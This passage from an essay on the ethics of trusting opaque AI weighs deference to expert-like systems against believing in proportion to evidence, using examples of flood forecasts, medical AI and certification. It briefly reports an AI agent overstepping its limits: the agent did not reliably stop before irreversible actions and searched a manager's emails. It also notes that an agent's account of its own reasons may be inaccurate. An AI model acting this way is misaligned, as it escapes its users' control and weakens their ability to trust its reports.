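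Familiarity also takes time, and AI systems change quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra came out only about eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, and the version between them showed some faults more than its predecessor did. Wood and Rebera acknowledge that developers may replace a model before anyone has finished reviewing it. If a handler's dog were secretly swapped every few weeks for a similar-looking one, he would be unwise to rely on his feel for the old dog.

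Still, most of what Wood recommends would improve a forecast. A handler who has spent months trying to make a system fail knows far more about when it fails than someone who has read one success rate, and he has tested it in conditions closer to those in which he will use it. If trust is reliance without monitoring, however, the handler doesn't trust the system very much, since his job is to watch and control it. The officer who sends him out trusts him to do that job, and the handler can promise to be careful and deserve blame if he isn't.

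The theatre manager can't attend OpenAI's training runs, but she can copy the handler on a small scale. She could watch the agent refund ten customers, including one whose card has expired. For longer jobs, Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that OpenAI advises users to say which decisions need their input and to tell the model to check with them before doing anything irreversible. This advice is sensible, but it works only if the agent stops and asks, which GPT-6.1 Astra didn't do reliably. She would be safer letting the agent prepare the refunds overnight and approving the payments herself in the morning. If the ten refunds go well, she might let it pay small amounts without her approval, and larger ones after a few months. When OpenAI replaces the model, she should repeat the ten-customer test before letting the new one make payments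 alone.

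## Two proposals for an ethic: deference as to an expert, and belief in proportion to evidence

The theatre manager made up her own rules for one agent and one job, but philosophers have also looked for rules that would cover opaque systems in general. One proposal is that people should treat a good opaque system roughly as they treat a good doctor, whose judgement they accept without being able to follow the reasoning. Another is that they should believe each output only as far as the evidence supports it, and trust only people.

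### An expert whose reasoning nobody can follow

Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, develops the comparison with doctors. Other philosophers who asked whether people demand more transparency from AI than from each other had in mind an ordinary person explaining an ordinary decision. Ross thinks experts are a better comparison. A patient would need something like a cardiologist's training to follow his reasoning completely, but she takes the tablets anyway, just as people leave their homes when a meteorologist says a hurricane is coming. Ross thinks they act reasonably and ethically, even with their lives at stake.

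Ross then argues that people want transparency mostly as a proxy for trustworthiness, since they want to look inside a system to find out whether they can depend on it. One of her headings is "If I knew what you know, I would not need to trust you". The patient believes the diagnosis because she trusts the cardiologist, and she trusts him because medical schools and licensing boards have vetted him. Ross concludes that trust can replace understanding as a sound basis for belief. If people can establish in a similar way that an opaque system is trustworthy, they may not need to see inside it. Her argument doesn't cover the loan applicant, who wanted to know why the bank refused her so that she could dispute the decision, but Ross claims only that judging trustworthiness is the main purpose of transparency.

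Robbins wanted to keep opaque AI out of "morally sensitive" decisions, such as loans and prison sentences, and treated its other uses as neutral. Ross replies that forecasting storms or harvests isn't neutral. People care more about accuracy than transparency in these forecasts because errors can kill, and that is an ethical reason. She calls a use "ethically significant" if it could substantially affect anyone's welfare. She thinks such uses need further scrutiny but doesn't rule them out, because a ban would harm the people the system could have helped.

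One weakness in her comparison is that a cardiologist's reasoning is opaque to his patient but not to other cardiologists, while a large neural network may be opaque to everyone, which is why Koskinen could find no accountable person who understood one. Ross can answer that the patient can't follow either the doctor or the network, so the patient's position is the same. But part of the patient's reason for deferring to the doctor may be that his colleagues could spot a blunder in his reasoning. Examiners can ask a trainee why he ruled out a blood clot, but they have to rely much more on results when they assess an opaque model.

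### Hardwig's layman

Ross takes her conditions for deference from Hardwig. In 1985 he described a layman who believes something because an expert does. The layman hasn't done the inquiry himself, isn't competent to do it, can't assess the expert's evidence and may not understand how it supports the conclusion. Hardwig thought the layman could still have good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons, and that his belief would then be rational. Ross combines the last two of these conditions and adapts the list to AI.

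| Hardwig's layperson | Ross's version for an opaque system |
|---|---|
| Has not done the reasoning | Neither people nor transparent models have done the task on this scale |
| Is not able to do it | Transparent models can't in practice do the task |
| Can't assess the expert's evidence or see how it supports his judgement | People can't explain the model satisfactorily in the time the task allows |

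The condition about transparent models responds to Rudin, who wrote in 2019 that she had not yet come across a high-stakes use that required a black box. Ross thinks whether a black box is required depends on the state of the technology and the skills of the researchers, many of whom have trained only in deep learning. The condition about explanation has a similar purpose. A company does not meet it if it could explain its model but doesn't want to pay to do so.

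Ross accepts that the condition about scale would exclude many systems already in use. The condition seems too strict, and improved accuracy should also count. Radiologists in Sweden were already reading every mammogram before the MASAI trial, so the software did nothing on a new scale, but it helped them find more cancers.

The list also establishes less than Ross suggests. Hardwig's conditions describe how little a layman may know and still believe rationally, but they don't give him a reason to defer. A man who has never cast a horoscope, couldn't learn how and can't make sense of the astrologer's charts meets every condition, but he has no reason to believe his horoscope. Hardwig's layman is justified because he has evidence that the expert has good reasons. Similarly, a model that meets Ross's conditions may be the only thing that can attempt a task and still be bad at it. The conditions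 are a sensible test of whether the model's opacity is avoidable, but people need the other parts of her proposal, certification and agreement, to find out whether it deserves deference.

### Licences for models

Since laypeople can't judge expertise directly, they depend on institutions that award degrees and licences and take them away from people who fall short. Ross would like something similar for AI, and mentions that standards bodies such as the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers have begun to work on it.

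People would have to rely more on a licence for a model than they do on a licence for a doctor. Boyd (2023), in *Black-Box Expertise and AI Discourse*, points out that laypeople judge a supposed expert not only by credentials but also by whether he gives reasons, explains himself clearly and responds to criticism. When he keeps his reasoning to himself, they find it harder to tell him from an "epistemic trespasser", someone who knows one field and pronounces on another. Boyd was writing about human experts, and one of his examples is a McKinsey report that estimated generative AI could add up to $4.4 trillion to the world economy, citing a proprietary database and more than a hundred unnamed experts. But the problem is at least as bad with an opaque model, because many models provide no reasons, and the reasons in a chatbot's output may have had nothing to do with how it produced its answer.

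Medical boards earned their reputation over generations, and nobody has certified AI for that long. Ross speculates that people could measure a model's history in epochs instead of years. An epoch is one pass through the training data, and a model may complete many in a short time. This is probably the least convincing idea in the article. A medical student who reads the same textbook a thousand times still hasn't treated any patients. Too many epochs can even make a network worse at new cases, because it starts to fit accidental features of its training data.

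Testing a model on old cases that the developers kept out of training is a better substitute for experience. Engineers could run a flood-forecasting model on forty years of river records in an afternoon and compare its forecasts with what the river did. That would give the model something like an experienced forecaster's track record, though the record would be a poor guide if somebody had since built a reservoir upstream.

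### When three models agree

Laypeople are also reassured when independent experts agree. Ross thinks there may be no better way to establish that an opaque model is trustworthy than to build several models, with different architectures and training data, and find that they agree.

Suppose the flood officer of a small river town asks three models whether the river will flood tomorrow. Each is right 90% of the time, and they all give the same answer. If their errors are independent, the probability that all three are right is 0.9³ = 0.729, and the probability that all three are wrong is 0.1³ = 0.001. So when they agree, they are right with probability

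0.729 / (0.729 + 0.001) ≈ 99.9%.

If the models always make the same mistakes, an answer they agree on is right 90% of the time, the same as one model's answer. Most real cases fall between this and full independence. The table assumes that a common cause makes all three models wrong on some share of the questions, that their other mistakes are independent, and that each model is right 90% of the time overall.

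| Questions on which a common cause misleads all three | How often they agree | How often they are right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 75% | 98.6% |
| 5% | 86% | 94.2% |
| 10% (all their errors) | 100% | 90% |

A shared fault that affects only one question in a hundred raises the chance of error in an agreed answer about tenfold, from 0.14% to 1.4%.

The difference is much larger when the models all forecast a rare event. Suppose the river floods on one day in a hundred, and each model is right on 90% of flood days and 90% of dry days. If all three forecast a flood, the chance of a flood is 88% when their errors are independent, but about 8% when their errors are fully shared. The officer would order an evacuation in the first case and perhaps only send someone to look at the river in the second, but she would see the same three forecasts in both.

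Different architectures and training data would remove some common faults, but Ross doesn't mention the data the models receive when they make a forecast. Three very different models may all take tonight's water level from the same gauge. If a branch has jammed the gauge, they may all fail to forecast a flood. Human experts can also share mistakes if they learned from the same textbook.

Adding models doesn't fix this. If a fault common to all the models affects 1% of questions, ten models that agree are right 97.4% of the time, slightly less often than three that agree. Ten fallible models are all correct less often than three are, but the fault makes all ten wrong just as often. Real questions vary in difficulty, and all the models get the easy ones right, so in practice the drop would probably be smaller or might not appear. Still, the officer would gain more from a second gauge than from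 seven more models.

She can look for shared errors in past forecasts. Two models that are each wrong on 100 days in 1,000 should both be wrong on about 10 of those days if their errors are independent. If they are both wrong on 60, they share most of their errors. Too much agreement is a warning even before she knows the outcomes. Three independent models with 90% accuracy should all agree on 73% of days. If they agree on 95%, either they are more accurate than she thought or they are making the same mistakes.

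When experts disagree, Ross thinks laypeople can reasonably side with a significant majority. A two-to-one majority adds little here. If the models' errors are independent, the answer two of them give is right 90% of the time, which is what the officer could have expected from a single model.

### Three questions about a flood forecast

Ross ends with three questions for anyone deciding whether to use an opaque system. Is the context ethically significant? Could a transparent process, human or artificial, do the task equally well? And do the benefits of succeeding outweigh both the downsides of failing and those of not doing the task at all?

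Suppose the town has a care home beside the river, and staff need ten hours to move everyone out. Engineers already have a forecasting model whose equations they understand, but it gives only six hours' warning. A company offers an opaque model that gives twenty-four.

The context is significant. The engineers' model can't do the task equally well, because an accurate warning that comes too late won't save the residents. Ross says doing a task "equally well" includes doing it fairly, so the officer should also check whether the opaque model is less accurate for the poorer villages upstream, which may have fewer gauges. If it is, she might use the new model for the town and keep the engineers' model for the villages.

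The question about costs and benefits is harder to apply. Suppose a timely warning prevents £2 million of harm, a missed flood costs £2 million and a false alarm costs £100,000. Taken literally, Ross's test rejects the model. The benefit of a warning is £2 million, which isn't greater than the cost of missing a flood, and it isn't greater than the cost of having no forecast either. But if the river floods ten times and the model gives warning of eight floods, with twelve false alarms, the town is better off by

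8 × £2,000,000 − 12 × £100,000 = £14,800,000.

The two floods that the model misses would also have caught the town unprepared without it. So the officer should compare how often the model succeeds and fails with what would happen otherwise. If the care home would stop sending someone to check the river at night, she should include that too.

Ross may have meant something like this. She says her guidelines are vague and that this suits the subject, citing Aristotle's advice to seek only as much precision as a subject allows. She also wants people to stay involved, because somebody has to decide how much it matters that a night-time evacuation would frighten sixty frail residents. The £100,000 figure depends on an unstated judgement of that kind. The calculation also depends on the figure of eight floods in ten, which the officer has to get from somebody.

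### Whether this is trust

Ross says that a tool's trustworthiness depends on its accuracy, reliability and robustness to slight changes in conditions, and on whether its predictions come from broad and representative data. These criteria concern how well the tool works and don't involve goodwill, commitment or the possibility of betrayal. They closely resemble the indicators of reliability in computational reliabilism, a theory of justified belief. A critic could therefore say that when Ross advises people to trust a certified model, she is advising them to believe its outputs because they have evidence that it is usually right. Agreement between models is more evidence of the same kind. If the critic is right, Ross's proposal is much closer than it looks to the proposal that people should believe in proportion to the evidence.

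She invites this objection by saying that trust in experts isn't fundamentally based on faith in their moral goodness. Her comparison with AI depends on this claim, but it isn't obviously true of human experts. Lawyers can lose their licences for stealing from clients as well as for incompetence. Di Nucci, in *Trusting Experts?*, argues that expertise is what makes an expert trustworthy, and he considers the case of a true expert who is "in pharma's pocket". This expert may know as much as ever, but a patient who learns who pays him would be wise to get a second opinion on that company's drugs. Software can't take a bribe, but its maker can adjust it to favour the maker's own products. Someone therefore has to vouch for the maker's honesty as well as the software's accuracy.

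The best reply on Ross's behalf starts from that need. The flood officer can't test the model on a thousand rivers, so she depends on a certifier, just as doctors and patients depend on those who certify medical software. The certifier would betray her if it took a bribe to overlook the model's faults.

*Putting explainable AI in context* supports this reply with an observation by Helen Nissenbaum about consent forms. A form listing the risks of surgery satisfies patients because they already trust medicine as an institution, with its long apprenticeships, boards and professional codes, and not because the list itself makes them trust the surgeon. The paper argues that accuracy scores and heat maps can't make AI dependable in medicine by themselves, because they don't give doctors a reason to trust the people who designed it. If this is right, trust isn't just another name for evidence, because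 laypeople need some trust before they can use the evidence.

The reply succeeds, but it defends trust in the certifier. The officer trusts the certifier and believes the model, much as Ortmann's biologists trust the people who tested AlphaFold. This arrangement also puts pressure on whoever stands between the certifier and the public. Buhr and Onder (2025), in *Trust and Artificial Intelligence in the Doctor-Patient Relationship*, describe a "reliability gap" that arises when neither doctor nor patient can verify a system's reliability. The patient then depends on the doctor to vouch for the system, which may overburden the doctor. The flood officer would be in the same position if the care home manager asked her whether the forecast was reliable.

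Legislators have tried to give people in her position a basis for trust. According to *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment*, the Act is an attempt to connect people's trust with the conduct of those they trust. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* reports a similar idea from earlier research, that citizens without technical knowledge regularly come to trust AI through proxies, including the public and private bodies around it.

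Those bodies can be opaque themselves. Cardiff University's *Opacity and trust in institutions* quotes a colleague of its writers complaining about an institution: "I don't see how they got from that data to that decision". The forager could have said the same of her app. If the certifier won't publish its tests, the officer has only replaced one opaque source with another. But an institution's opacity is often easier to reduce than a network's, because a court can order a certifier to hand over its records, and the certifier's staff can explain a decision to an inspector.

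### Whether an AI's verdict replaces one's own reasons

Suppose the officer has good grounds to defer to the model, but she has watched this river for twenty years and disagrees with tonight's forecast. Ross's proposal leaves open whether she should put her own opinion aside.

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) thinks some AI systems could count as "artificial epistemic authorities" because they are reliable and better placed than their users to answer certain questions. He first considers a view he calls AI preemptionism, on which the system's verdict replaces the user's own reasons. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends a similar view about human authorities. The main argument for preemptionism is that if a source is right more often than you are, you will do best by adopting its answers, because mixing in your own opinion will only bring back some of your mistakes.

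Lange raises three objections, and thinks each is more serious for AI than for human experts. The system may lack information that the user has, but its success can lead her to assume it has taken everything into account. She may keep relying on a bad source, because an AI system doesn't hesitate or show self-doubt as a struggling human expert might. If she replaces her own reasons with an unexplained verdict, she has no reasons left to think with.

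He prefers a "total evidence" view, on which the verdict joins her own reasons as one more, usually weighty, reason. In practice she should defer by default but withhold or reconsider her deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same error.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
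- She has independent evidence that the system plausibly didn't consider.

On an ordinary night, an officer who follows this rule does what a preemptionist would do. But Lange's view and preemption differ about how confident the officer should be, even when none of the exceptions applies, so Lange's view is not just preemption with some exceptions added.

Suppose the model is right 90% of the time, the officer is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. In 100 yes-or-no forecasts, they would agree on 66 and be right on 63 of those. They would disagree on the other 34, and the model would be right on 27 and the officer on 7. The argument from track records is therefore correct about which answer she should choose.

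But if the model's verdict replaced her own reasons, she would be 90% confident in every forecast. If she weighed it together with her own reasons, she would be about 95% confident when she agreed with the model and 79% confident when she didn't, and both figures would be well calibrated. She would also know when to ask for help, because seven of the model's ten mistakes occur in the 34 cases where they disagree. Calling a river engineer on those nights could catch most of the mistakes.

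This benefit depends on her forming an opinion before she sees the model's, and on her knowing roughly how good her judgement is. Someone who overrates her judgement would do better to follow the model and say nothing. Lange adds that people who keep weighing their own reasons are less likely to lose their skills, which they will need if the model fails.

Lange also concludes that few current systems qualify as authorities. To qualify, a system would need sustained accuracy in its domain, continuing checks on its reliability and some way for users to notice when they shouldn't defer to it. Narrow medical imaging systems that have gone through rigorous clinical validation come close. Lange thinks it is reasonable to distrust a system that doesn't meet these conditions, and he doesn't attribute that distrust to a dislike of new technology.

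### Belief only on sufficient evidence

The rival ethic draws on *The Ethics of Belief*, an 1877 essay by the mathematician W. K. Clifford. It describes a shipowner who is about to send emigrants to sea in an old ship that he suspects may not be seaworthy. He talks himself out of his doubts by recalling that the ship has survived many voyages, putting his trust in Providence, and dismissing ungenerous suspicions about the builders. He watches it leave with a light heart, and collects the insurance money when it sinks in mid-ocean.

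Clifford says the shipowner is guilty of those deaths even though he sincerely believed the ship was sound, because he had no right to believe it on the evidence before him. He would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely. Clifford concludes that it is always wrong for anyone to believe anything on insufficient evidence. The owner's trust helped him stop asking questions.

Babushkina gives a similar example about AI in *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*. You have to decide whether to take home an animal you can't see as a family pet. Your only information comes from a classifier called BCSE ("Best Classification System Ever"), which reports how likely the animal is to be a dog. The system has an advertised "high success rate", but every wolf in its training photographs stood in snow, and it learned to recognise wolves by the snow. You don't know that the success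 rate holds only for pictures like those. Babushkina argues that a responsible person has an obligation to assess her reasons to believe an output before she decides what to do. Clifford would add that someone who brings the animal home without doing so has done wrong even if it turns out to be a dog.

Clifford's rule suggests a threshold of evidence, above which a person may believe and below which she may not. David Hume's earlier rule, that a wise man proportions his belief to the evidence, is more flexible and suits forecasts better. If the evidence supports a 40% chance of a flood, the officer should be 40% confident that there will be one, rather than believing outright that there will or won't be.

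On this approach people don't need to trust AI at all, and some philosophers think they shouldn't try. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues that people can rely on AI but can't trust it, because it has no emotions and nobody can hold it responsible for what it does. AI satisfies a "rational" account of trust, which requires only a prediction that the other party will perform, but Ryan says this account describes reliance rather than trust.

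So far Ryan agrees with Hatherley, but he also objects on practical grounds that calling AI trustworthy diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use it. If a flood model fails and people say it betrayed the town's trust, they may forget to ask who sold it without testing it on narrow valleys. Ross could reply that her proposal doesn't excuse developers, since she wants outside bodies to check their work. That is fair, but a company that can call its product trustworthy will probably do so whether or not anyone has checked it.

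Mainz reaches a similar conclusion from an opposing premise. He argues against Hatherley that medical AI may be capable of trustworthiness, but he also thinks reliability is what matters. A patient who wants to know whether she has cancer doesn't need a theory of trust if someone can tell her how often the system is right.

### What developers, deployers and users would owe

The duties in the table follow fairly directly from what Ross and the philosophers on the other side say, though none of them divides people's duties this way. Deployers here are organisations that use a system, such as the town council.

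| | Deference as to an expert | Belief in proportion to evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Show that a transparent model couldn't do the task as well, and submit the system to outside certifiers | Report how often the system is wrong and in what kinds of case, including the tests that went badly |
| Deployers | Use the system only for the task on its certificate, look for biased results and leave value judgements to people | Test the system on local cases, tell users how much its outputs are worth and answer for the harm it causes |
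| Users | Check that the certificate is current, then defer unless one of Lange's exceptions applies | Believe each output as firmly as the evidence allows, and look out for defeaters |

The two sets of duties would often lead to the same behaviour, but not always. Suppose the officer finds a free, uncertified model and compares its forecasts with the river for ten winters. Under the ethic of evidence, she may believe the model as strongly as that record supports, but under the ethic of deference she would have to wait for a certificate. If a certified model has no published test results, someone who defers to it as to an expert can use it, while someone who follows the evidence must first ask how often models with that certificate turn out to be wrong.

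Some recent writers use "trustworthiness" for duties that belong in the right-hand column. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) calls a system trustworthy when it gives a particular user adequate grounds to rely on its outputs, verify them, contest them or decline to rely on them. By this definition, a model can be trustworthy for an engineer who knows how to read its error figures but untrustworthy for a care home manager who doesn't. Developers would have to ask who will use a system before calling it trustworthy. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), a paper from Google, likewise asks developers to make systems that others can prove wrong and to track where information comes from.

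### People who cannot weigh the evidence

Clifford imagined a man objecting that he was busy and had no time for the long study that would make him a competent judge. Clifford answered, "Then he should have no time to believe." This rule is hard for people who use AI to follow. A nurse may see fifty automated alerts in a shift, and she can't look up a validation study for each one.

More accuracy figures won't necessarily help her. As with the mammograms, an accurate system can still give mostly false alarms, and only about one in twelve of the flood model's warnings would be correct. If developers publish accuracy figures and users misread them, everyone has followed the ethic of evidence as well as they could, but the users still have badly mistaken beliefs. The council could help by printing "about one in twelve of these warnings is followed by a flood" beside each warning.

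The ethic of evidence also allows people to rely on others. Clifford says that someone who knows no chemistry may believe a chemist if he has reasonable grounds to think the chemist is honest, is in a position to know and has used good judgement. The nurse can therefore believe an alert because the hospital's safety team has tested the system. But she needs grounds for thinking the team is honest and careful, and those will probably come from its reputation and her past dealings with it. She is then doing much the same as Ross's patient, who trusted her cardiologist because a board had vetted him.

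People may also have to act before they have enough evidence to believe anything. William James complained in 1896 that Clifford cared too much about avoiding error and too little about missing the truth. The flood officer can partly avoid this dispute, because Clifford's rule restricts what she may believe but still lets her take precautions. If the water is rising and the evidence about the model is thin, she can accept its warning as a premise and start moving people without believing that the flood will come.

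### Evidence from the seller

The officer's evidence may also come from the company that wants her to buy the model. Even if each figure it publishes is accurate, the selection can mislead her. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time on every river. The company tests it on 20 rivers, with 50 forecasts for each, and advertises only the best result. The model has about a 63% chance of scoring at least 90% on at least one river. An officer who sees only that river's result and proportions her belief to the evidence will be overconfident, even though she has made no mistake in reasoning.

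*The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) describes "institutional advantage", in which an organisation's market position or power to shape the evidence takes the place of good grounds for its claims. The paper contrasts an open-source group, which earns its standing with code that anyone can audit, with a monopoly that locks its customers into opaque software. Companies with this advantage, it argues, use phrases such as "responsible practice", which sound like justification but don't make the companies accountable as justification would. If most towns in the region already use one large company's model, the officer may take the model's popularity as a sign of accuracy when it only shows that switching is expensive.

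Certifiers don't necessarily solve this problem, because a certifier that depends on developers for its income has a reason to be generous to them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to rate their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top grades to many that later failed. The seller's influence therefore threatens Ross's ethic too, and may threaten it more, since a user who defers to a certificate has less reason to examine the tests behind it.

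Both ethics therefore require someone other than the seller to choose the tests. Several councils could pay for them jointly, pick the rivers without telling the company in advance, and publish every result. The officer could then read the figures for twenty rivers instead of one, including some in valleys as narrow as her own.

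## What trust and belief each require of explanation

The flood officer could do her job without an explanation of the forecasts, provided that someone other than the seller had tested the model. The rejected loan applicant wanted to know whether the bank had used her surname, and she couldn't have learned that from test results, however accurate the credit scores were. An explanation may help someone decide what to believe or challenge somebody who has power over her, and it can be necessary for one of these purposes but not the other.

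### Does trust need an explanation?

Public bodies often say that people will trust AI only if it is explainable. In its 2024 policy on its own use of AI, for example, the Australian government describes low public trust as a problem and asks for that use to be transparent and explainable. Baron (2025) rejects this reasoning in *Trust, Explainability and AI*. He argues that although some kinds of trust plausibly require explainability, the kinds that suit AI do not.

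Baron went through his argument step by step in a radio interview, *AI, reliability and trust* (2025), an episode of Philosopher's Zone. He starts with reliance and, like Durán and Jongsma, thinks a doctor can find out how accurate a diagnostic system is without looking inside it. He then imagines someone finding an alien device in a field. The device recommends recipes, and nobody could explain how it works, even in principle. But its recommendations keep suiting her taste, and after a while she can rely on it. The person who finds the alien notebook in Lackey's example has no such track record.

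Baron counts Nguyen's unquestioning attitude as a moderate kind of trust. Baron thinks a person can reasonably stop questioning a system that has worked well for a long time, as people do with most of their technology. A person may also decide to stop for practical reasons, because constant questioning would get in the way of using the system. Another moderate kind of trust involves giving a system discretion, roughly as someone gives a lawyer power of attorney, and expecting it to do what its makers said it would. If a car breaks down, the manufacturer may have betrayed the owner, but the car hasn't.

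Strong trust also involves expectations about motive. If you trust a friend in this sense to feed your cat, you expect her to do it out of goodwill or because she takes your request seriously. You can't reasonably expect that without some idea of why she acts as she does, so Baron accepts that strong trust plausibly requires an explanation. But, like Hatherley, he thinks it would be a mistake to trust present AI systems in this way, even with an explanation. People can still have strong trust in those who design, sell and use the systems.

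The recipe device makes the argument look easier than it is, because its owner tests it every evening and a failure ruins only one dinner. Many systems fail rarely, with serious consequences, and in conditions that nobody thought to test. In 2021, for example, Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed the car down. Testers could run thousands of hours of daytime driving without finding this fault, but an accurate account of how the software identified traffic lights might have revealed it. Baron can accept this, because he says only that explainability isn't strictly required and agrees that it helps people rely on a system. But a company that hasn't tested its software at night lacks the other evidence it would need to do without an explanation.

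Ning Fan replied to Baron in *Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness*. As Robertson (2025) describes the disagreement in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, Baron holds that people can appropriately trust an unexplainable system if they have good inductive evidence from past cases, while Fan holds that opacity disqualifies such a system as an object of trust. Robertson sides with Baron, whose case he thinks is stronger than Fan allows. Mitchell (2025) argues more cautiously that opacity by itself should not entirely prevent people from trusting an AI system, and leaves open whether they have other reasons not to.

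### Acting on someone's behalf

Anyone who takes Fan's side has to say what a good record leaves out. An earlier article, von Eschenbach's *Transparency and the Black Box Problem* (2021), offers one answer. In his view, a client can trust a broker to manage his savings only if he has good reason to believe that she is competent and would act on his behalf. Competence is enough for a barista, on whom a customer merely relies. Suppose the client is committed to fighting climate change, and the broker, who knows this, earns him a healthy return by investing in coal power. He may feel betrayed even though he made money. Von Eschenbach concludes that a client needs some insight into how and why a broker does what she does in order to trust her.

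Von Eschenbach applies this to Deep Patient, a neural network that researchers used to examine twelve years of medical records from 700,000 people. It was better than simpler algorithms or humans at predicting several diseases, including schizophrenia and some cancers, but the researchers didn't know how it reached its predictions. On his account, it was reliable, but nobody had the evidence needed to judge it trustworthy. He wants reasons for the particular decision and doesn't demand a complete description of the network, since one of the broker's brain wouldn't help her client either.

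The broker example supports a weaker conclusion than he draws from it. The client can find out about the coal shares from his account statement, which lists what the broker bought but not her reasons. If the theatre manager's agent keeps a log, she can likewise find out that it went through her old emails. Even a completely opaque system can leave a record of what it did. The broker's reasons matter more for predicting what she will do next. If she bought the coal shares by mistake, she will probably sell them when the client complains, but if she thinks his principles are silly, he should find another broker. An agent's account of its own reasons may be inaccurate, so the manager would probably learn more about how it will handle its next job by testing it than by asking it to explain itself.

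Von Eschenbach thinks opaque systems fail his test, so he turns to what he and others call the socio-technical system, which includes the people and organisations around the software. A patient trusts her doctor, the doctor trusts a technician, and the technician can understand explanations that would mean nothing to the patient. Von Eschenbach also allows that people can accept an opaque system's output on expert advice while remaining sceptical of the system. But the doctor and patient then depend on whatever evidence the technician has. That may be only a heat map of uncertain accuracy, or it may be good test results, which are the sort of record that Baron thought was enough.

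### What a good record leaves out

Everyone in this debate can accept that a record of correct outputs can justify believing the next one. Baron and von Eschenbach also agree that trust in someone's goodwill is properly directed at people. But Baron holds that a good record can make it appropriate to trust the system itself without any explanation, while von Eschenbach and Fan reject this.

Baron and von Eschenbach disagree partly about what "trust" means. Baron counts unquestioning reliance as trust, whereas von Eschenbach takes trust to be a moral relationship with duties on both sides. Von Eschenbach might have found little to object to if Baron had written "unquestioning reliance" instead of "trust".

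Whether someone who has only an AI system's track record may stop asking how the system works depends on whether the record covers everything she cares about. A record therefore seems to be enough for a biologist who only wants to know where a protein's atoms are, but not for a loan applicant who cares which facts the lender used. For an AI agent, the answer depends on what testers count. A record of finished jobs would not show that the agent had searched through a manager's emails, but testers can count such overreach too.

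In Baron's example, Centrelink, the Australian welfare agency, tells someone that she owes it a large sum, and officials can say only that the AI worked it out. Baron says she needs an explanation that would enable her to challenge the decision. He can still deny that trust in AI requires explainability, because she may want to challenge the debt whether or not she trusts the system.

### When explainability fosters trust

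Some people make a weaker claim, that explanations build trust even if trust is possible without them. Ferrario and Loi, in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (2022), work out what would make this true. They use "trust" for reliance with little or no monitoring, as they did in their reply to Hatherley. Explainability fosters trust in an AI system, they say, if and only if it meets two conditions:

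- It supports a justified belief that the system is trustworthy, which here means roughly that it is reliable.
- Because of that belief, the user monitors the system less.

For an explanation to "support" a belief, it has to both justify the belief and help cause it. Ferrario and Loi also require, following Alon Jacovi and colleagues, that trust be warranted, meaning that the system's actual trustworthiness causes the trust. A doctor who stops checking the software because it has a pleasant interface doesn't meet these conditions, even if the software is excellent. Neither does a doctor who has read and believes the software's test results but has stopped checking only because her hospital gives her no time to.

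They then consider a doctor who uses a diagnostic system and argue that explanations are unlikely to foster her trust in it. She can't learn how often the system is right from an explanation of an output, but she can learn it from tests alone. If she uses explanations to examine suspicious outputs, she is monitoring the system, which is the opposite of trusting it in their sense. Explanations may have helped engineers find faults during development, but somebody still has to test the improved system, and she can base her belief on those tests.

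Their conclusion changes when we consider the patient's trust. The patient trusts the doctor and the system together, a pair they call the "AI-user dyad". Suppose a dermatologist and her software disagree about whether a patch of skin is cancerous. The software is more accurate on average than doctors with her experience, so she hesitates to overrule it. She then looks at a heat map and sees that the pixels that mattered most to the software's answer are far from the patch. She now has a good reason to follow her own judgement. The software is no more accurate than before, but the doctor and software together may be, so patients have more reason to trust the pair partly because the doctor doesn't trust the software completely.

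Ferrario and Loi seem right that a doctor who uses explanations well is checking more, but they slightly underestimate how much she can learn from explanations about a system's reliability. If a heat map shows that the software responds to the ruler that dermatologists often place beside a suspicious mole, she learns that its good record may not extend to clinics that don't use rulers. They are right that a system that has succeeded on many varied cases deserves more confidence than an explainable one tested on a few, but this doesn't help her choose between two systems that have passed the same tests. Learning about the ruler gives her a reason to check more, however, so this explanation would not foster trust by their definition. It would still be useful, though a hospital that judged explanations by how much trust they fostered would count it as a failure.

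Ferrario and Loi's point about pairs of doctors and AI systems is also partly a prediction, and they say researchers should measure whether explanations make pairs more reliable. They say explainability is a meaningful proxy for a pair's reliability because large amounts of test data on doctors working with AI are hard to get. The Swedish screening trial has since provided such data for a whole programme, though a patient can't tell from it how good her own radiologist is.

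Explanations that do win the doctor's trust raise a further difficulty. *Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI* argues that a decision-maker has to think critically about an explanation to benefit from it, but that trust in Nguyen's sense discourages this. The doctor therefore can't easily both trust the system and benefit from its explanations. One suggestion in the paper is to divide the work between people. For instance, a hospital might ask one specialist to examine the explanations for a sample of scans each week, so that the radiologists could read scans more quickly. Explanations could also help investigators trace a malfunction afterwards, even if the radiologists had stopped reading them.

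### What explanations do to acceptance

In a randomised study published in *JAMA* in December 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians resist bad advice. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at chest X-rays, and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

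Each participant saw two cases without AI advice, as a baseline, and six with a model's predictions. Three of the six used a standard model, and three used a model the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to predict pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. About half the participants also saw heat maps as explanations. Participants were right 73.0% of the time on the baseline cases.

| AI advice | Change in accuracy from baseline | 95% confidence interval |
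|---|---|---|
| Standard model, no explanation | +2.9 points | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model, with explanation | +4.4 points | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 points | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model, with explanation | −9.1 points | −13.2 to −4.9 |

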